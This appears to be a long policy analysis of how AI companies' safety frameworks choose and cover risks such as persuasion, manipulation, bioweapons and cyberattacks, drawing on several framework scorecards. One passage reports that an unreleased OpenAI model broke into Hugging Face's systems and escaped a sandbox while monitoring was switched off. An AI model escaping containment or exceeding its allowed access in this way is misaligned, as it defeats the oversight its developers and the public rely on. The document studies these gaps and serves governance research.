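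The critics' best evidence is the old threshold, which described a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model might persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen or an engineer to disable a chemical plant's safety system, and those outcomes could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could reply that no such model existed, but it continued to track biology and cybersecurity even though it said in the same document that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in such areas.

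The need for a wider response does not distinguish persuasion from other risks either. For models at the Critical level in biology, OpenAI's framework commits the company to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. It makes a similar promise about policies and tools for cyber defence. OpenAI still keeps its own thresholds and safeguards for both risks.

The reasons are more convincing for ordinary influence campaigns. No one can know before a release who will set up a network of false accounts, so it makes sense to look for such networks among existing users. But this justifies adding monitoring. It does not explain why OpenAI excluded extreme persuasive ability even from the research tier, which it created for abilities that do not meet its criteria but may still lead to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear weapons in that tier even though it could not study them fully.

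Since the change, the Preparedness Framework has not required OpenAI to hold back a model because of its persuasive skill, however great. The Model Spec instead describes the behaviour OpenAI wants. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

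### What the law adds

A company that signs the safety part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must include all four of the Code's risks, such as harmful manipulation, even if one doesn't meet the company's own criteria for inclusion. METR (2025), in a template for frameworks under the new rules, reads the Code as also requiring each signatory to describe how it will assess and mitigate its systemic risks.

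The other main source of new duties is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which concerns "catastrophic risks". OpenAI's second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), follows the Act's definition of these risks. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework's entry on loss of control also reflects the Act, as it includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same.

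The legal thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the legal threshold is one-fortieth of OpenAI's for deaths and one two-hundredth for damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. However, the words "single incident" again make it hard to include harms that accumulate, such as a thousand separate frauds that cost $1 million each and add up to $1 billion.

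The two documents compare as follows.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks | Compliance with frontier AI laws |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Named, but no specific tier |
| Cyberattack | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers |
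| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with two thresholds | Treated as a source of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | Spread over several research subjects | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory |
| Manipulation | Left to other policies | Named, but no tiers described |

The law changed little for the risks OpenAI already tracked. The new document's upper two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks repeat the older High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. In a few places, the new document commits OpenAI to less. For example, it bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but has no equivalent of the older rule that halts development at the Critical level.

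Manipulation is the clearest addition. OpenAI defines it broadly as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples include election interference and influence operations. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so new. It estimates the likelihood and severity of the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to do this for manipulation. It also repeats the view that the best defence may be to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand. Under the four steps of coverage, OpenAI has named the risk and pointed to a general safeguard, but it has set no threshold and promised no particular test.

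Similarly, the heading "CBRN" includes nuclear weapons, but the tiers beneath it describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains this omission by repeating its 2025 points about secrecy and materials. The law has led companies to name more additional risks than they have set thresholds for.

The new entry is still harder to remove than the old one. In 2025 OpenAI could remove persuasion by changing its own policy, but removing harmful manipulation now would put it at odds with a code it has signed. It has also promised to review the newer framework at least once a year and to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

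### Other explanations for the choice

OpenAI's five tests are its stated reasons for including a risk, but a company may have other motives for arriving at the same list. Imitation is the easiest to document because OpenAI admits to some of it. Besides acknowledging Meta's criteria, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. The newer framework credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind. Companies also meet in industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose feedback OpenAI says it may use when it assesses risks. Such borrowing and contact would help explain why so many frameworks have the same structure. But OpenAI admits mostly to copying method, and its list still differs from Meta's, so companies that share a method can choose different risks.

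There is good evidence that governments also influence which risks companies include. OpenAI considers legal and policy mandates and feedback from the US government and its partners, and promises to consult national security officials about nuclear risks. Its Critical threshold for biology uses a US government category, the most dangerous class of agents on a list kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials had worried about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure long before chatbots existed, and had specialists who could help a company define these dangers. But OpenAI also tracks the risk of machines automating AI research, which officials had no comparable history of worrying about, so government priorities cannot explain the whole list.

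Commercial interest is a plausible reason for leaving out a risk, but it is harder to show. A threshold can delay a product, which gives a company a reason to avoid thresholds for abilities it sells. Persuasive writing is useful to advertisers, and a model that can do an employee's work is attractive to employers, though the same ability might eliminate jobs. No published document shows that OpenAI left out persuasion or job loss for this reason.

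The commercial explanation also doesn't fit the tracked categories well, because they include some of OpenAI's most valuable abilities, from which the company expects some of AI's greatest benefits. Tracking them has also delayed its work and raised its costs. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, and new monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. Some of these measures were a response to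 the break-in rather than to the Critical threshold, but a company choosing risks only for its own convenience would be unlikely to have chosen cybersecurity.

A company may also choose the risks that its staff already know how to evaluate. OpenAI's 2025 announcement describes the tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations and continuing safeguards. That description is narrower than the five tests, and it could make the selection circular. If a company hires biologists who write good evaluations, biology then counts as measurable, while a subject for which the company has hired nobody continues to fail that test. This could explain why lists change slowly, but it does not explain well why OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023 and had already defined levels for.

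Of these four, imitation and government influence have the most support in the documents. Both are compatible with the five tests, since a company may learn of a risk from officials or competitors and then apply its criteria honestly. The return of manipulation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account, because the company said its methods for assessing that risk were still immature in 2026. By then, however, the risk was on a list that the company had agreed to follow.

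### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI may soon change how it chooses which risks to include. On 18 August 2026 it said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for a broader approach. The new version is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and to take better account of the environments in which models work. OpenAI says it intends to involve outside organisations. The announcement includes no publication date or new list of risks.

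The break-in exposed a weakness in when OpenAI applied its safeguards, more than in which risks it had named. In 2025 OpenAI had already warned, under cybersecurity, that a model able to get past monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted code) could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

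Accounts also differ on who will apply the new criteria. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has meanwhile kept using the existing levels. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

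Several publications since August suggest where the revision is heading, although none is the new framework itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. The company says it is working on a framework to codify such practices, but not whether this will replace the Preparedness Framework or exist alongside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews at the research, internal use and public release stages. A model has to pass review before it moves to the next stage, whichever of the listed dangers it may pose.

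Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed going further. In a blog post, they called for thresholds common to all developers. Each developer would show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass the next threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. A limit on general ability could catch a dangerous model even if nobody had foreseen the particular harm. But perplexity does not measure skill with pathogens separately from skill in persuasion, so a company would still need another way to decide which harms to test for and which safeguards to build.

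## How large are the documented gaps, on paper and in practice?

The gaps on paper are large when measured against what older hazardous industries do. In an assessment by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, the best company framework earned about a third of the available marks. Companies have a better record on the White House commitments of 2023. By the end of 2024, they had published evidence of meeting about half of what they signed, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Both results depend on what the companies chose to publish, and several companies have since weakened their promises.

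### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI assessed the same twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. The 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it measures risk and decides what level is acceptable, which safeguards it uses, and who makes and checks the decisions. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than hedged ones such as "we may consider".

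On SaferAI's criterion for how often a company tests its models, for example, Anthropic earned 100% because it set both a fixed interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver earned 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Seven companies earned 10% or less. METR had counted nine frameworks that specify when or how often the company will test, so at least four of those nine were too vague to earn more than 10%.

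Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The other seven companies scored between 8% and 18%, with Cohere lowest, and the median for all twelve was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural, because other industries have had decades to develop their methods. So they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. This is a more useful comparison because each part of it already exists in some company's framework.

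| Group of criteria | Median company | Best existing answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for decision-making, where companies have the most existing practice to copy. Banks and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees and internal auditors. Nobody has an equally mature method for estimating how much risk a new AI model carries, and even the best answers combined score only 39% in that area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt known practices for decision-making, but that the practices needed to estimate risk may not exist yet.

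The White House Accord of September 2026 deals with the first kind of gap. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Those three have now signed the Accord, which commits them to having an internal team check their controls. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well for a board committee that oversees risk. The Accord does little about the second kind of gap because it contains no threshold or definition of acceptable risk.

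SaferAI's ranking warrants some caution. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and Siméon Campos, who led the earlier proposal behind the criteria, also co-authored the study. G42's third place may therefore partly reflect a shared idea of what a framework should contain. The scores also predate revisions to the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft frameworks, and the addition of a second framework by OpenAI. Finally, the researchers scored whether a company promised a process, not how good the process was, so a company could score well for clear thresholds that it had set far too high.

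### Unexplained omissions and unknown risks

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk areas, usually chosen from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They seldom explain why they leave out the others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the excluded risks don't meet them.

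Cohere is an exception. It explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks and a model's ability to copy itself, because it considers the research on them immature and often lacking in clear threat models. Even if one disagrees with that reason, it's odd that Cohere gave one and still scored no more than 10% on the criterion. Someone else applying the same checklist might have scored it higher.

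The lowest scores in this group are for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. Nine companies scored 0%, and the other three scored at most 10%. A company could make such a commitment by promising open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a particular harm in mind and the company adds any serious risks they find to its list of risks. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them promises to look for unknown risks.

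Meta does somewhat better once a model is in use. It describes periodic workshops and allows for adding new areas of risk to its framework, which earned it 50% and 75% on two criteria. But Meta updates its list only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. A model that made most of a new kind of attack easy but left one step to a human might not trigger an update.

Acceptable risk is nearly as poorly defined. To set a risk tolerance, a company has to state how bad an outcome would be and how likely it can be before the company acts. None of the twelve does this. xAI names an outcome, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but gives no probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance or a one-in-a-million chance. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming,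 2025) reports that Stuart Russell asked AI companies to show an annual risk of losing control below one in a hundred million, which he described as the standard for nuclear reactors. No company has shown that it could estimate such a number, which is one reason to doubt that framework text alone can close this gap.

SaferAI also found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards in use, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. This seems too sweeping, because an outsider could check xAI's release limit of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The finding holds better for the rest of the industry. Safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6%.

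### Do laws and other texts fill the gaps?

A risk that companies leave out of their frameworks may still appear in a law or an international agreement. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, checked for this by scoring 21 texts against 29 risks. The texts include the EU AI Act, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments at the first AI safety summit in 2023. A text scored 0 if it didn't mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if it backed these with penalties, audits or other enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

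| Category of risk | Average score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and knowledge | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Company frameworks did better than the EU AI Act on the risks that companies write most about. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 and the Act 1.3. On security and conflict, Anthropic averaged 2.3, OpenAI 2.0 and the Act 0.5. Google DeepMind matched Anthropic's scores in both areas. But on economic and systemic risks, Anthropic averaged 0.3 and Google DeepMind 0, and both averaged 0.3 on human and societal risks. Franklin argues that the strong areas give a misleading impression of how much the frameworks cover overall.

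The direction of that contrast is believable because it matches what the frameworks name. The exact numbers are less reliable because they are one author's scores in a forum post, although Franklin published the underlying excerpts and asked readers to challenge them. The numbers are also inconsistent. Franklin reports that no company framework scored 3 on any risk, but an average of 2.3 requires at least one score of 3. Either Franklin gave some company text credit for enforcement or the averages are wrong.

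Franklin's score of 2.3 out of 3 for Anthropic is also much more favorable than SaferAI's 34%. The two scales measure different things. Franklin awards a 2 for any specific requirement or recommended practice, which a framework with a threshold and some safeguards easily meets. SaferAI's score depends on how detailed the safeguards are, who verifies them and how the company knows they are sufficient. Someone who read only one of the two studies could conclude that Anthropic's policy on the same subject was strong or weak, depending on the study.

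An MIT project has covered far more documents by having a language model read them. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted the method on more than 950 documents from the AGORA collection, using the list of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Six documents is a small sample for judging a classifier.

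In the later version, with about 1,000 documents, attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security were among the risks that the most documents covered, along with privacy, poor reliability and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists five at the other end:

- the welfare and rights of AI systems
- risks from many AI agents interacting
- the loss of economic and cultural value of human work
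- concentration of power
- environmental harm

"Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model did not interpret this category well enough for the result to be reliable.

Most of these documents are US government proposals, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative points out, so the mapping provides little direct evidence about company pledges. But it suggests that American lawmakers haven't been filling the gaps companies leave. Franklin and the MIT team used different texts and methods, and both found thin coverage of economic harm. A ranking by number of documents is limited, though, because one binding law on concentrated power could matter more than fifty bills that mention privacy.

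### What became of the White House commitments?

A company can also promise to act on a risk and then do nothing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for this among the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Eight of them joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. When the eight joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

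Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Most of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

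The average score was 53%. OpenAI had 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, followed by Amazon and Meta at 67%. These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Early signatories did better than later ones, but early signing is hard to separate from forum membership because six of the seven early signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September, so signing early does not seem to have made much difference by itself.

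The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from had the highest average score, 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received full marks anyway. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment, even though Apple scored 0%. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of C2PA, the standard that OpenAI cited when it dropped persuasion, so they already had a shared technical method and an industry body to maintain it.

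Companies published much less about how they guard model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, apparently because it counts Palantir as 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Ten or eleven of the 16 companies scored 0%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, for practices such as a secure environment for the weights or a programme to detect insider threats.

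Model-weight security is also the commitment for which public documents are the weakest evidence. A company that described its defences in full would help attackers, and none of the signatories had promised to publish this information. Some of them hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. But each indicator in this group was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible. A score of 0% means that outsiders have no basis for believing the company's promise, but it does not show that the company broke it.

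The red-teaming results show more about which risks companies cover. The detailed text of the White House commitments lists five areas that red-teaming should give significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. So the companies had promised to test for bias as well as to research it. Of the signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of red-teaming that covered every area. Meta and Google earned the points for both internal and external red-teaming but missed the one for coverage.

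Public reporting is similarly uneven. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. Seven reported on the societal risks of their models, and five published safety evaluations. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Some of these scores are generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave the point because the commitment did not say what protecting children would require. They were stricter about Meta's promise to share information with governments and other companies. Meta claimed to have met it by publishing material on its models, but they counted only what a company shared beyond its public documents. Salesforce claimed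 credit for a programme that pays people to report security flaws, but did not say whether the programme included its AI systems, and received no credit.

The study also cannot show what the commitments changed, since a company earned the same point whether it started a practice because of the pledge or had already planned to. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each promise and what they would have done without it. Anthropic already keeps a page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, but readers cannot tell from a company's own list whether the actions were enough.

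### Why the rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), last updated in July, covers both what companies promise and what they do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and "existential safety" (preparation for AI that humans might not be able to control). They used public material and companies' answers to a voluntary survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

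Companies scored worst on existential safety, where the highest grade in the table was a D+. (The accompanying text says that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but understates how poor the grades were.) Expert grades leave more room for judgment than Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no indicators. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and a finding that companies fall short supports its case, but it names the reviewers and publishes the evidence they used.

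The table compares the three assessments for the companies that appear in at least two of them.

| Company | Framework text, SaferAI | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | – |
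| xAI | 16% | – | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three columns, even though the methods differ considerably. The order below them depends on what the assessors looked at. Meta beats Google DeepMind by one point in SaferAI's assessment because it commits more explicitly to modelling how harms come about and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind uses more optional wording. That lead is too small to mean much, given how much judgment went into the scores. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard not included in the table, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that such assessments also credit work such as safety research and the reports published with each model.

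An assessment of conduct can also change when a company's documents have not. The previous edition of the index, in December 2025, had considerably lower grades for current harms than earlier editions, and Cumming attributes much of the fall to incidents involving ChatGPT. Reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. SaferAI would not have picked up these incidents, because its researchers read only the frameworks, which deal with catastrophes.

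These differences matter when someone cites a ranking as evidence of a particular gap. Microsoft's 73% shows that it published evidence for most of what it promised in 2023, much of which was fairly easy to do. Its 18% shows that its plan for severe risks was thin by SaferAI's standard before the 2026 revision. Neither figure shows whether Microsoft's models are safer than Meta's.

### How commitments have weakened

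Two companies changed their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new wording. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams fuller versions of its publications. It also went from promising to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to saying that it may do so. The final version left out specific capability thresholds that an earlier draft had contained. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI's Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability by then.

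Google DeepMind's changes in its third version were harder to spot. The second version defined one level of danger in AI research partly as progress at double the 2020 to 2024 pace. The third refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, without giving a number. The company previously said it "will" update its safety case in response to red-teaming and new threat models, but now says it may do so if monitoring shows a need. The third version also replaces three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding on a release.

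OpenAI has dropped a commitment to look for new categories of risk, and no other company has adopted an equivalent. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included a workstream for this and acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Its 2025 framework scored no more than 10% on identifying new risks, as did every other framework assessed.

A looser text does not necessarily mean weaker safety. A company may have learned that its original threshold measured the wrong thing, or it may have simplified its public document while strengthening its internal rules. Google DeepMind has also added "tracked capability levels" since SaferAI faulted it for having too few gradations. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind explained the changes that SaferAI identified, so outsiders cannot tell whether those changes fixed a flaw or weakened a commitment.

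Promises to stop work have attracted the most criticism. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for stopping development, but SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for a clear and binding promise to stop. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. The four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and were seeking defence partnerships. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

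Anthropic's change was the most significant, because its policy was the oldest and had centred on this promise. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

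That condition rests on an argument about competition. If one developer stops and an equally capable rival continues, the dangerous model is still built, and the developer that stopped has less say in how the industry handles it. Anthropic had already accepted part of this reasoning in version 2.2, where it said it might lower its required safeguards if another company reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

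The argument is reasonable for one company but troubling if the whole industry adopts it. When every developer measures its own risk against what competitors are doing, one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the next to relax. Meta's threshold also depends on comparison, because it applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a harmful scenario. A pledge to pause regardless of competitors was one of the few promises that could stop standards from falling this way. A company with close rivals may rarely have a significant lead, so the new condition could excuse Anthropic in most situations where the old promise would have applied.

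Anthropic explained its revision, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues note that it published extensive reasoning and treat this as evidence that companies can change their frameworks openly. Openness makes the change easier to judge, but people who relied on the earlier promise still have less assurance than before.

### What a low score can hide

A company with a low score could reply that its internal practice is stronger than its public text, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this is possible. Security teams have good reasons to keep some details private, and lawyers may advise against a precise promise that could later become a liability. California's SB 53 has increased that legal concern by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A careful company might therefore write "may" where it fully intends to act. OpenAI's two-week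 pause in training in August 2026 shows that a company can take costly steps beyond what a plain reading of its thresholds requires.

Although SaferAI's method would underrate a company that did careful work and published little, it would also overrate one that wrote good promises and neglected them. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. OpenAI warned in 2025 about models that could escape a sandbox, but wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped one in July 2026.

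In reply to the companies' defence, Stelling and colleagues say they chose criteria that they believe belong in a public document. If a framework is partly meant to let outsiders hold a company to account, careful work in private does not make up for a vague text. This argument is persuasive for a question such as who has the power to stop a release, which a company could answer without helping an attacker, but less so for the details of how a company protects its model weights.

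An independent audit could show which companies are doing more than they say, depending on what the auditor may examine. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. G42 promised an annual external audit of its compliance. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. Under the Accord, the new external auditors will report to a committee of each company's board, so the public may learn little of their findings.

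## How far is deliberate misuse covered?

AI companies have made their most detailed promises about the rarest kinds of misuse. Most large American developers have set a threshold for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with tests to detect when a model reaches it and safeguards to add if one does. For fraud, nonconsensual sexual images and deceptive election material, which already harm many people, the companies rely mainly on rules for users and on separate pledges that set no thresholds.

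### Biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The table summarizes the thresholds in their frameworks as of the end of 2025.

| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice with a known threat. Critical: help for an expert with a dangerous new one, or doing the whole job unaided | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: defeating many hardened systems without human guidance | High: stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
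| Google DeepMind | Enough help for people with limited or moderate resources to add to the expected severe harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected severe harm | Tighter security for the weights, and a reasoned case for release |
| Meta | Described outcomes, such as modestly skilled people making a known weapon | Described outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company | High: no release until the risk is lower. Critical: development stops |
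| Microsoft | Meaningful help for someone with a general scientific education | A similar scale, based on the help an attacker gets | Further review, and extra security and safeguards before release |

OpenAI and Microsoft describe how much help a model gives and to whom, while Meta describes the disaster that could result. Meta's approach focuses on real harm, but the company still has to judge whether a model's help would be enough to cause it.

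At the High level, OpenAI asks for security controls and safeguards against misuse. Staff can defend the safeguards on three grounds: the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who get past the refusals in time to prevent unacceptable harm, or only trustworthy people have access. Staff must identify the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to a safeguard and report how well that safeguard works.

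These rules complete all four steps of coverage, but the last step is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, supports the general direction of the misuse safeguards but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the release, announce the change to its safeguards and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the competitor, but this would require little if the competitor had almost no safeguards.

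### Why nuclear and radiological weapons get less

OpenAI has no capability threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, citing the secrecy and physical barriers described earlier. It does build in safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and tests whether its models refuse to answer them. If a model turned out to offer real help, OpenAI would strengthen those safeguards in consultation with the US government, but the framework doesn't specify how.

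The argument is persuasive for nuclear bombs. Governments control the materials, so a chatbot's advice would leave most of the obstacles in place, and a company can't easily write tests about classified information. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and therefore need no fissile material or classified bomb design. OpenAI considers nuclear risks substantially more severe than radiological ones, which explains why its nuclear research comes first but not why radiological weapons have no threshold.

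### How much help is "meaningful"?

Even biological risk is hard to measure. OpenAI's High threshold depends on "meaningful" help, but the framework doesn't quantify how much help that is. OpenAI relies largely on written tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026)*, the safety report for its most capable public model, describes four that measure whether the model can solve the kind of laboratory problem that stops beginners.

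Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct. On virology problems, it scored 56%, against a mark of 31% based on the performance of strong experts. It scored 48% on a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, above the mark of 36%, but 41% on published ones, below the mark of 54%. The fourth test covers know-how that people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra scored 63% on it, below the mark of 80%, but most of its misses were refusals. OpenAI counted these as correct, on the cautious assumption that the model knew the answers, which raised the score to 90%.

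As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, but it says laboratory studies may still change this conclusion. It also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

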